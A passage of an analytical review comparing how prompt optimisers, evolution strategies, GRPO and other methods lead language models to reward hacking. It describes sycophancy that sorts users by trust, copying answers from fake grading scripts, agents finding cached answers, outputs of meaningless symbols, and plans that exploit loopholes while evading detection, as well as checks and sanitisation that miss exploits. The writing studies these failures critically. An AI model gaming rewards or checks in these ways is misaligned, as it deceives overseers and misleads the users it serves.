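| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

This count overstates what the automatic checks achieved. The placeholder row refers to the deleted rubric, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught that prompt, after the optimiser had already promoted it. The language model that wrote the two edits with too many examples was probably never given the limit they broke. Its instructions allowed three examples, while the check allowed one.

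### What the checks missed

Six edits passed the four checks and got the Teacher's approval but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tasks exposed these six edits. However, a rerun can't detect damage from edits that raise the score, as the most misleading ones did.

The keyword boilerplate could have passed all four checks, since it needs only a short instruction and no examples or tools. Hidden test cases would not expose it, because the same judge scores them. Wahi notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that new inputs can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on the judge for every input. Deleting the tax rules could also have passed, and tests with the same labelling error would have rewarded it. In both cases, the remaining safeguard is the Teacher, a language model with weaknesses similar to the judge's.

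The limits on edits also have gaps. One edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change. The search for tool instructions matches only phrasings its author anticipated. The optimiser can revise a draft that the Teacher rejects up to three times and retains the earlier objections, so it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of improving the edit.

Wahi rewrote the code-quality judge's instructions over four rounds, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the initial 46.3%. Agreement then rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. That is 28 matches instead of 25 on 54 codebases, a small difference for single runs. The reference ratings were also imperfect, because engineers had rated only 15 of the codebases and a language model calibrated on their ratings had labelled the other 39.

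All these results come from one author's field report. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and every model belongs to the same family. Wahi's best evidence that the optimised prompts generalise comes from a 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the hidden ones. But there were only 19 hidden cases, so the 10.5-point rise amounts to two more passes. The incidents show that these failures happen in real systems, but Wahi recorded them while doing other work, so they can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen.

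### Exploits written in plain language

Anyone who read the optimised prompt could have noticed the keyword boilerplate. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, which they revised in June, tested whether prompts generally reveal exploits better than a trained model's reasoning does. They ran GEPA and reinforcement learning in three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

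| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer | Pays for following the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Respond to users who raise false or speculative ideas | Pays for agreeing with users who have trusted AI advice uncritically |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticise the result | A judge reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward |

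Biddulph and Carroll checked whether prompts optimised by GEPA described the exploit, and whether models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it in their reasoning before answering. They compared the two methods across a range of hacking rates. In all three environments, most GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while models that hacked at similar rates after reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently.

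The difference was especially clear in Targeted Sycophancy. One GEPA prompt instructed the model to search its memories of the user for signs of trust or scepticism. The model was to confirm the user's suspicion if the user had followed advice without checking it, but call the same kind of suspicion a delusion if the user had consulted professionals. The models trained with reinforcement learning also learned to treat the two groups differently, but they very rarely mentioned it.

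Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it first, which favours prompts in the comparison. Exploits in coding tasks usually require planning, so they are easier to find in a model's reasoning.

In two of the three environments, no GEPA prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words. They partly closed the gap by giving GEPA sample responses from a model already trained on the task, which helped even without that model's reasoning. Any remaining gap limits what a prompt can reveal about training, because the missing reward could come from exploits the prompt doesn't describe.

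### Removing the hacking instructions

Because the exploits are written in the prompt, a developer can delete them and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation and used a language model to do it. In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, sanitising a prompt removed the division of users into believers and sceptics but kept the instructions to cite psychology and give professional-sounding advice. Sanitisation generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward.

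The rise in true reward is partly due to the design of the environments. Following a hint to a wrong answer lowers accuracy, so removing the instruction to follow hints should raise it. If an agent used an exploit only on tasks it could not solve honestly, removing the exploit would lower the proxy reward but might leave the true reward unchanged.

Sanitisation sometimes left phrases that still caused hacking. Some hints in Hinted MMLU were fake grading scripts that contained an answer. A prompt that began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy that answer more often, although it contained no instruction to copy. In Targeted Sycophancy, a leftover instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of hacked responses had a similar effect. Biddulph and Carroll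 found that sanitisation reduced hacking in these cases but did not eliminate it. They think a careful human reader could spot such phrases, which is plausible because each optimisation run produces only one prompt.

Some harmful prompts are harder to recognise. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward so that it searched for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics. The resulting prompt was readable throughout, and added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to ordinary instructions. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, which few readers of the prompt would have predicted. It fell mainly because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

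For the same reason, limiting the number of edits is a poor substitute for a KL penalty. Wahi points out that one added line can change an agent's behaviour greatly, while a long addition may hardly change it. An instruction's position also matters. When Wahi told agents without file tools not to call such tools, putting the instruction at the end of the relevant section fixed two of the four cases that had timed out. Moving it to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

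A finished prompt also reveals little about why the optimiser wrote it. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) criticise GEPA and similar methods for not recording the cause they assigned to each failure. When GEPA started from a defective prompt that scored 23.81% on GSM8K, it lowered the score further.

Reading the prompt cannot reveal an exploit that the agent uses without being instructed to. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the required self-criticism even before any optimisation, so the prompts GEPA produced did not need to include an instruction to omit it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the task's wording until the model behaved honestly before optimisation. Wahi's agents likewise found the cached answers by looking through their working directory, so their prompts did not need to mention the files.

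## Evolution strategies compared with GRPO on a reward that ignores correctness

Evolution strategies (ES) update a model's weights by scoring noisy copies of it. Unlike prompt optimisers, ES leaves no readable instructions for a developer to inspect. It is also different from program evolution, which edits code. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking than GRPO, based on an experiment in which the reward depended only on the length of the answer.

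### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give brief answers. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest correct answer and set the reward to

R = −| length of response − length of shortest correct answer |.

The training used only two prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, with the target "8", and the other was a logic question about penguins, with the target "No". Because "8" is one character long, any single character earned the full reward on the sum, whether or not it was correct.

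Both methods generated 30 responses per prompt in each of 1,000 iterations, and each setting had four runs. The trained models were then tested on eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is, with 20 responses sampled for each question. The table gives the results for settings with an average reward above 0.85, on a scale where 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters too long. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

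| Method | KL penalty (β) | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

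With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes learned to respond with a short string of meaningless symbols. A larger β prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking in any ES run, even though ES had no KL penalty.

### Hacked runs and the averages

Qiu and colleagues left hacked runs out of the averages, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs without reward hacking. The table does not show how many of these there were. The hacked runs probably had high rewards and high KL divergence from the original model, so leaving them out would lower GRPO's averages for both. This may explain why the KL divergence appears lowest when there is no KL penalty.

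The number of runs is also small. If 30% of ES runs hacked, a set of eight would still show no hacking about 6% of the time. Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much as those of ES, but this figure matches the ratio between the most variable GRPO setting (0.062) and the least variable ES setting (0.004). For the best-scoring setting of each method, the ratio is about 5.

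Those two settings also had nearly the same reward, 0.911 for GRPO and 0.919 for ES, and neither led to hacking. Of the two, ES had the lower KL divergence and did not need a search for the right β. GRPO shifted its responses strongly towards the target length only when Qiu and colleagues combined a high learning rate with a low β, and this combination also produced the hacking.

Neither method came close to the reward available from the exploit. A model that answered all eight test questions with one arbitrary symbol would score 0.999, because the targets are only one to five characters long. The best ES average was 0.919, which means its responses missed the target by 162 characters on average. Most ES responses scored close to 1, so a minority of long ones probably caused much of the gap. The exploit would therefore still have raised the ES reward when training stopped, and ES might have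 found it in a longer run.

The table also omits accuracy. A model that answered "77" when asked for 12 × 7 would earn the full reward without producing nonsense. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as a stand-in for accuracy and say the two correlate strongly, but KL divergence does not measure how many short answers were right.

### Noise once per response or at every token

Qiu and colleagues' first explanation is that GRPO introduces randomness at every token it samples, so a long response gives it many chances to pick a token that leads to an exploit. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, a 200-token response has a 2% chance of containing the exploit, and a group of 30 such responses has a 45% chance of containing it at least once.

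ES adds random noise once to the weights of each copy of the model. The copy then answers deterministically, so it cannot produce an unlikely symbol through random sampling. But the noise can make that symbol the most probable token, and the copy will then choose it every time it sees the same prompt. ES may therefore find different exploits from GRPO, but not fewer.

The explanation also depends on how the copies choose their tokens. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that training for reasoning often scores randomly sampled responses. ES trained this way would have noise in both the weights and the tokens. Qiu and colleagues changed both the source of the noise and how the models chose tokens, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

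### Averaging over nearby models

Their second explanation is that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) writes the objective as the expected reward under random noise in the weights:

J(θ) = E[ R(θ + σε) ].

Here θ is the current set of weights, ε is random noise and σ is its size. This average is called a smoothed score because it blurs sharp peaks and dips in the reward. An exploit that requires very precise weights will fail in most of the noisy copies, so it will get a low smoothed score.

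Suppose honest behaviour scores 0.8 in every copy, while an exploit scores 1 in copies where it still works after the noise is added and 0 in the others. If the exploit works in 5% of copies, its smoothed score is 0.05, so ES favours honest behaviour. If it works in 90%, its smoothed score is 0.9, and ES favours the exploit.

The result also depends on what a copy does when the exploit breaks. If a share s of copies keeps the exploit and the rest score b, the smoothed score is

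s + (1 − s) · b.

A copy that loses the exploit might return to honest behaviour and score 0.8. An exploit that survives in only 5% of copies would then have a smoothed score of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81, and ES would slightly favour it over honest behaviour. Smoothing therefore protects against fragile exploits only if copies score badly when the exploit breaks. Simple exploits, such as giving the same short answer to every question, may not be fragile.

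GRPO also averages, but over sampled responses. Training can make those responses less random, until an exploit that began in 5% of them appears in nearly all. In ES as Qiu and colleagues use it, the noise added to the weights stays the same size throughout training, so ES can make an exploit reliable only by moving to weights where the exploit still appears despite that noise.

A preference for one behaviour over another can affect training only if the search finds both. If one of 30 copies finds the exploit and the other 29 score 0.8, standardising the scores gives the exploiting copy a weight of about +5.4. With the step size that Qiu and colleagues used, this weight moves the model about 9% of the way towards that copy. Later copies must find the exploit again before it can spread.

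Qiu and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes a jagged reward easier to optimise, but write that direct evidence "still needs to be obtained". Researchers could test this by adding noise to the weights of a hacked GRPO model and counting how often the hack survives. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work by Lehman and others in which ES produced networks that better tolerated changes to their weights, but tolerating weight noise isn't the same as resisting hacking. The experiment comparing ES with GRPO used a simple reward, a single turn and no tools, so it provides little evidence about agents.

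### The Qbert bug

ES has exploited a faulty reward before. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used ES to train small neural networks to play Atari games. In Qbert, the player scores points by hopping between platforms and normally advances after completing a level. One network completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the network quickly collected almost a million points.

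Another network found a different exploit in the same game. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The network lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it another life, so it repeated the cycle instead of completing the level.

The bug was unreliable, and when Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 runs scored low. The network still averaged 263,242 points, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the networks from the other two training runs. An exploit worth a million points would beat an average of 16,673 even if it worked only 2% of the time. Averaging therefore protects much less against unreliable exploits when a game or evaluator can give a huge score than in the worked example above, where the exploit scored only a quarter more than honest behaviour.

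In each round, this ES also scored 798 noisy networks, kept the best 50 and gave the highest scorers among them the most weight, rather than optimising a plain average. An exploit that still worked in 5% of the networks, about 40 of them, could therefore fill most of the 50 places, however badly the other networks did. The Qbert result refutes a general claim that ES resists reward hacking, but this selection makes it weaker evidence against the smoothing argument for the version of ES that Qiu and colleagues used.

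Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested a version of ES that uses the scores of all its noisy networks, which is closer to the one used by Qiu and colleagues. Its best Qbert run averaged 12,775, so it does not seem to have found the bug. Each version had only three training runs, so the difference between one run finding the bug and none finding it could easily be chance. Both versions also often got stuck on poor strategies, such as keeping the Seaquest submarine at the bottom of the sea and shooting at enemies until it ran out of oxygen. Getting stuck in this way may prevent ES from finding exploits as well as better strategies.

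### A reward for admitting ignorance

Several researchers from the conciseness experiment later had to design a reward that ES could not exploit. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to teach models to judge their own knowledge. A model answered a factual question and, when prompted separately, said whether it knew the answer. The two responses agreed if the model answered correctly and said it knew the answer, or answered incorrectly and said it did not.

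Park and colleagues warn that rewarding only this agreement invites reward hacking. A model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrongly and claiming ignorance each time. The same simple behaviour works on every question, so it could plausibly survive noise in the weights.

They therefore gave one point for a correct answer and one for agreement between the model's assessment of its answer and the answer's actual correctness. Under this reward, a model that always answers wrongly and labels its answers wrong earns one point per question, while a model that answers correctly and labels its answers correct earns two. Trained on this reward, Qwen2.5 3B became much better at identifying which of its answers were correct, and its accuracy rose from 35.67% to 51.20%. The change in the reward, not the choice of ES, removed the incentive to hack.

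### Replications and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison of ES with GRPO on mathematics and reasoning tasks. GRPO was more accurate in seven of eight pairings of model and task. The two groups overlap on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target:

| Model | ES in Qiu and colleagues | Best GRPO variant in Qiu and colleagues | ES in Abdi and colleagues | GRPO in Abdi and colleagues |
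|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 31.0% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two groups' results agree closely on ES but differ by more than 20 points on GRPO. GRPO's results evidently depend heavily on implementation and tuning, so the hacking that Qiu and colleagues observed could also depend on their version of GRPO.

Abdi and colleagues also found that ES damaged an ability the model already had. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best value, and it kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 iterations, ES had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO had.

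Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence, without a KL penalty for either method. When they trained on each task separately for 300 iterations, ES was more accurate than GRPO on all four. But 300 iterations per task in sequence damaged earlier skills, so they used 100 for the following comparison:

| Measure | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
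| KL divergence on Countdown after training on it | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| KL divergence on chemistry after training on mathematics | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Change on IFEval, a test of following instructions | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Total size of the change in weights | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The first row agrees with the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues reported, but they measured it only on short questions much like those used in training. The second row shows that an ES model can stay close to the original on the trained task while changing a lot elsewhere. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage of ES "is not universal". The size of the effect varied widely across their three runs.

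They attribute the large weight changes to leftover noise. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so the scores there carry almost no information and each update moves the weights at random. If d is the number of weights, T the number of iterations, N the number of noisy copies and α the step size, the total change grows as

size of change ≈ α · √(d · T / N).

With about 4 billion weights, 30 copies and α = 0.00075, the formula predicts a change of about 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 and 173.00. Noise rather than learning can therefore explain nearly all of the movement.

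Hoy and colleagues also moved the original model's weights gradually towards those of each trained model and beyond. Accuracy on the trained task rose and fell sharply in the direction of the GRPO model but changed slowly in the direction of the ES model. This fits the idea that ES settles on behaviour that tolerates changes in the weights. But these rewards checked for correct answers, so the test does not show whether exploits are more fragile than honest solutions.

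Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained with ES are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. The evidence on forgetting makes this doubtful, since random drift could also weaken guardrails that the training task never tests. Neither Abdi and colleagues nor Hoy and colleagues measured whether it does. The 2026 conference poster by Qiu and colleagues repeats the claim about reward hacking and lists forgetting as future work.

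### Tool-using agents trained with ES

A possible exploit appeared when *Coverage, Not Credit* (Ge, 2026) used ES to train small tool-using agents. Each agent made a plan, chose a tool, called it and wrote an answer. The main reward was 1 for a correct answer, with 0.15 extra for choosing the right tool and 0.15 for a valid call. One agent, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved its success rate on its training tasks from 73% to about 92%.

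Ge compared ways to divide the noise among the four stages. Dividing it evenly worked at least as well on the training tasks as concentrating it on the stage that seemed to cause failures. On 96 unseen functions, however, concentrating the noise gave a success rate 4.7 points higher. Ge suggests that part of the gain from even division came from the answering stage, which may have learned to pass on a constant correct answer supplied by the test software. This would raise the training score without improving tool use. Ge did not test this explanation, and the result comes from six pairs of runs.

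Ge also describes a problem that could make ES look safe. In an early study of 24 runs, the noise was too weak to change any answer, so every version of the method had the same success curve and none could have learned an exploit. The conciseness experiment does not have this problem, because ES clearly shortened the responses.

*Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) uses a related method for agents. For each question, it adds random noise to a small set of extra weights and keeps changes that bring the agent closer to the known answer. It later trains the model on data collected this way. If the agent reaches the right answer by a shortcut, the model could learn that shortcut, as in training on selected outputs.

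Developers have also applied ES to larger agent systems. In the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), Sakana AI used a form of ES to train a model that chooses which of several large language models should handle each turn of a coding task. The training tasks involved editing files and calling tools, and the final reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The trained model could still learn to favour a language model that cheats on tests, even though it only chooses among them.

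Sakana AI trained a second system, Fugu-Ultra, with GRPO and no KL penalty, using some of the same coding tasks. Its account of the training gives no hacking rate for either system. Even with those rates, the two would be hard to compare, because Fugu-Ultra writes instructions for the other models as well as choosing among them.

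## Four optimisers given the same loopholes and the same number of samples

Most comparisons of optimisers have also changed the model, the evaluator or the search budget. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, kept these largely the same while comparing four methods on SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems with known loopholes. The methods were reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, repeated prompting and best-of-n sampling.

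The loopholes are in laws, contracts and policies. The model plays someone subject to the rules, such as a traveller buying airline tickets, and writes a plan to earn as many points as possible. The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. A plan exploits a loophole if it obeys the rules as written but defeats their purpose.

SocioHack has three subsets:

- **Historical:** 32 environments based on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. The missing amendments serve as the answer key.
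- **Synthetic:** 20 environments that a language model wrote around a planted loophole and human annotators checked.
- **Fictional:** the 20 synthetic environments moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, with the same rewards, rules and loopholes.

### One round of training

Each round of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches added so far. It then writes six plans.
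2. Gemini 3 Flash acts as a simulator with fixed weights. It matches each plan to a list of possible actions, works out their consequences and adds up the points. The model in training sees neither the list nor the rules that determine the consequences.
3. The training software converts the points into rewards and updates the model's weights.
4. Gemini 3 Flash writes a patch for each successful exploit, and the software adds it to the prompt for the next round.

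Ten rounds give 60 plans per environment. Each rollout is a single written plan, without tool calls or any chance to react to events, so SocioHack does not test how an optimiser handles a long chain of actions.

The reward for a valid plan is

R = η + q,

where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it does not, and q is its rank among the valid plans in its group, from 0 to 1. A malformed plan, or one that violates a patch, gets 0. Suppose one of six plans violates a patch, three are valid but beat no record, and two set new records. If the ranks are evenly spaced, the rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 2.

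The update uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The average reward here is 1, so the advantages are −1, −0.5, −0.25, 0, +0.75 and +1. Because the reward depends on rank, training can continue after a patch removes the most profitable loophole. The best remaining plan still gets a positive advantage, even if it earns far fewer points than earlier plans.

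### The three alternatives

Best-of-n draws all 60 plans from the original model in one pass and adds no patches. Liu and colleagues credit each method with every loophole it finds, so their best-of-n results measure the range of loopholes across all 60 plans, not the quality of the one plan it would select.

Iterated prompting and reinforcement learning both add patches after each round, but only reinforcement learning changes the weights. Comparing them is therefore the best test of what weight updates contribute, although the two methods find different loopholes and so their patch lists diverge.

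The evolutionary method adapts *EvoPrompt*, a prompt optimiser from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023). Unlike GEPA, EvoPrompt does not diagnose failures from transcripts. Its genetic version picks two parent prompts with probability proportional to their scores, and a language model combines them and alters the result. Each round doubles the population with new prompts, then keeps the better half. Liu and colleagues evolve plans instead of prompts, start with plans from best-of-n, and add one new plan per round.

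Optimisers given the same number of samples can require different amounts of computation. EvoPrompt needs one step to combine the parents of each new plan and another to alter the result, while reinforcement learning has to compute weight updates.

### The airline-ticket example

In one historical environment, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The answer key has ten amendments. Several concern hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller who wants to reach the layover city buys a cheap connecting flight and leaves there.

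One plan produced by reinforcement learning recommended buying hidden-city tickets, booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead, comparing total costs including fuel surcharges, taking only carry-on luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. Liu and colleagues count it as matching nine of the ten amendments. Iterated prompting also found hidden-city ticketing, but its later plans mostly applied the same trick to other pairs of cities.

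EvoPrompt proposed two separate tickets through a connecting airport, which would save $107. It also recommended avoiding detection with "micro-entropy pulses" and "biometric mimicry", neither of which is a real airline practice. The simulator could reward made-up practices like these, so evolution kept and elaborated them.

The count of nine amendments seems generous. Liu and colleagues treat comparing fuel surcharges, which is ordinary shopping, as exploiting a gap in how surcharges are audited. A plan that lists many tips can match many amendments even if it describes few actual exploits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, may give too much credit to broad strategies.

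Their two checks of the judge also give different results. In one, two annotators agreed on 83 of 100 pairs of plans and patches, and the judge agreed with them on 65 of those 83 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55). In the other, a third annotator settled the disagreements, and the judge agreed with the final label on 93 of 100 pairs (a kappa of 0.86). Settling the 17 disputed pairs could have raised the judge's agreement from 65 pairs to at most 82, so the 93 must come from different labels or different pairs.

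### Recall of known loopholes

Recall is the share of patches in the answer key that match at least one of a method's plans. The last column below averages the published results over all 72 environments.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional | All environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 56.1% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 54.8% |
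| Best-of-n | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 53.0% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 46.1% |

Reinforcement learning has a clear lead only on the historical rules. The percentages for those rules are consistent with a total of 320 patches, ten per environment. If that is the total, reinforcement learning matched 196, best-of-n 172 and EvoPrompt 171, so reinforcement learning led by less than one patch per environment. EvoPrompt's lead on the synthetic set is negligible. The figures have no error ranges, so chance could explain some of the larger gaps too.

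Weight updates seem to help when the optimiser has to work around patches. Reinforcement learning beat iterated prompting on all three subsets, by 18.4, 5.5 and 1.2 points. But iterated prompting did worse than best-of-n on two of them, so adding patches to the prompt of an unchanged model can make its search less productive.

Training is a less convincing explanation for reinforcement learning's lead over best-of-n on the historical rules. The first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each environment matched 44.37% of the patches on average, compared with 33.75% for best-of-n. This lead of 10.6 points shrank to 7.5 by the end. A run's first strategy presumably comes early, when training has hardly changed the model. Reinforcement learning's lead over iterated prompting did grow, from 12.5 points after the first strategy to 18.4 at the end.

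### Planted loopholes and one-pass sampling

Liu and colleagues suggest that iterative methods gain less on the synthetic and fictional sets because the weaknesses in each environment centre on one planted loophole. Once a method finds that loophole, patching it leaves little else to discover.

Early updates can also steer the search away from a loophole it hasn't found. Suppose each plan from the original model has a 5% chance of using the planted loophole. Best-of-n then has a 95% chance of finding it in 60 plans. Reinforcement learning has a 26% chance of finding it in the first six plans, before the first update. If it doesn't, the update reinforces other plans, which could lower the chance to 1% for each later plan. The overall chance of finding the loophole in 60 plans would then be 57%.

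This explanation fits the fictional results but not the synthetic ones. The two sets have the same rules and planted loopholes, yet best-of-n came last on the synthetic set and first on the fictional one, with a difference of more than 16 points. Unless the difference is chance, the new setting must have affected what the model proposed or how the judge matched it.

The historical loopholes are publicly documented, so the model's pretraining data may have included descriptions of them, which may also help to explain the historical results. All four methods start from the same model, but reinforcement learning may be better at drawing out what the model learned in pretraining.

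### What each search found

Precision is the share of a method's strategies that match any known patch. On the historical rules, it was 90.85% for reinforcement learning, 84.34% for best-of-n, 79.32% for iterated prompting and 78.73% for EvoPrompt.

A language model also sorted the historical strategies into ten kinds of exploit, sometimes giving a strategy several labels. Threshold evasion, such as staying just below a limit, accounted for 50% of the labels for reinforcement learning and 51% for iterated prompting, but 35% for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning and iterated prompting both use a growing list of patches, which is a likelier cause of their similar shares than weight updates, since only reinforcement learning updates weights. EvoPrompt leaned more towards technical circumvention, which made up 32% of its labels, compared with 1% for reinforcement learning. This fits the invented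 technology in EvoPrompt's airline plan.

Liu and colleagues measure novelty as the share of strategies that match no known patch, after removing near-duplicates:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Iterated prompting | 11.3% | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 10.9% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

An unmatched strategy lowers precision but raises novelty, whether or not it is a new loophole. Reinforcement learning produced only 29 unmatched strategies on the historical rules. Liu and colleagues write that most unmatched strategies are legitimate behaviour that happens to score points, so the higher novelty rate is weak evidence that reinforcement learning discovers new exploits.

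The judge also rated how feasible each plan would be for a real person or organisation to carry out, from 1 to 4. On the historical rules, reinforcement learning scored 2.80, iterated prompting 2.78 and EvoPrompt 1.91. Weight updates thus made almost no difference to feasibility. EvoPrompt's plans received the highest ratings for potential harm, but their low feasibility makes them less dangerous.

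Liu and colleagues pooled strategies from the different methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds to test how well the strategies survived new rules. Those from reinforcement learning lasted markedly longer than those from EvoPrompt, although each set needed about the same number of patches when considered separately. Many of EvoPrompt's strategies seemed different but failed once the shared patches accumulated.

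### Temperature, KL penalties and weight resets

Liu and colleagues varied the training settings on three historical environments covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. The baseline used no KL penalty and a sampling temperature of 1. A higher temperature makes a model choose less probable words more often. Each environment's recall is a multiple of one tenth, which suggests ten patches in each, or 30 in all.

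| Setting | Average recall | Patches matched, if there are 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 21 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.57 | 17 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.70 | 21 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.80 | 24 |
| KL penalty, β from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67–0.73 | 20–22 |
| Entropy regularisation, three strengths | 0.63–0.73 | 19–22 |
| Weight reset every three steps | 0.67 | 20 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.3 led to only four fewer patches, which could be chance. Recall for the insider-trading rule varied between 0.3 and 0.6 across the settings without a clear pattern. The temperature results are more convincing together, because average recall never fell as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.5. This supports the idea that varied samples find more loopholes. But Liu and colleagues do not report the same sweep for best-of-n, so it is unclear whether temperature affects recall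 through training or only by making the plans more varied.

The KL results provide little evidence about long training runs. With one update per round, the model had only ten updates in which to move away from its original behaviour, so the penalty had little time to grow. Entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the objective that depends on how varied the model's word choices are, also had no consistent effect.

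Reinforcement learning changed only a small set of added weights. Resetting those weights every three steps discarded what they had learned, but lowered recall by just one patch. On these three environments, most of the discovery therefore needed only fresh samples, the patch list and a few recent updates, not learning that accumulated over the whole run.

### Larger penalties and repeated patches

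Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20 and left the rewards unchanged. The penalty for an account suspension, for example, rose from its usual 100 points to 2,000 at the highest setting. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still recovered most historical loopholes at 20 times the usual penalty. A plan that stays within the written rules may incur no penalty, in which case multiplying the penalties does not affect its score.

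Repeated patching had a larger effect on scores than on the underlying exploits. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five historical environments:

| Environment | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans passing in the last round | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
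| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

They interpret the results as an arms race without a stable end. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans kept the structure of earlier exploits but used wording that appeared to comply with the patches. Many patches had restricted the visible way of earning points but not the mechanism behind it.

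The pass rates complicate this interpretation, because in four of the five environments no plan passed in the last round. The patches may have closed the useful loopholes, or they may have become so strict that they also blocked honest plans. If the last round still had six plans, the 17% pass rate for airline tickets comes from a single plan, so these rates are also very imprecise.

Results can vary a lot between runs. The airline run's 65 loopholes matched 70% of the amendments after 100 rounds, while the single plan described earlier matched 90% in a run of ten rounds.

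### Transfer to other rules and models

When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the historical environments, its best saved version scored more than 15 points higher on the synthetic and fictional sets than models trained directly on those sets. That implies a recall of about 67% or more on each, higher than any method in the main comparison. The comparison with those methods isn't fair, because this model had first practised on other environments and the researchers identified its best version from results on the test sets. The result does suggest that some of what the model learned applies beyond a particular regulation.

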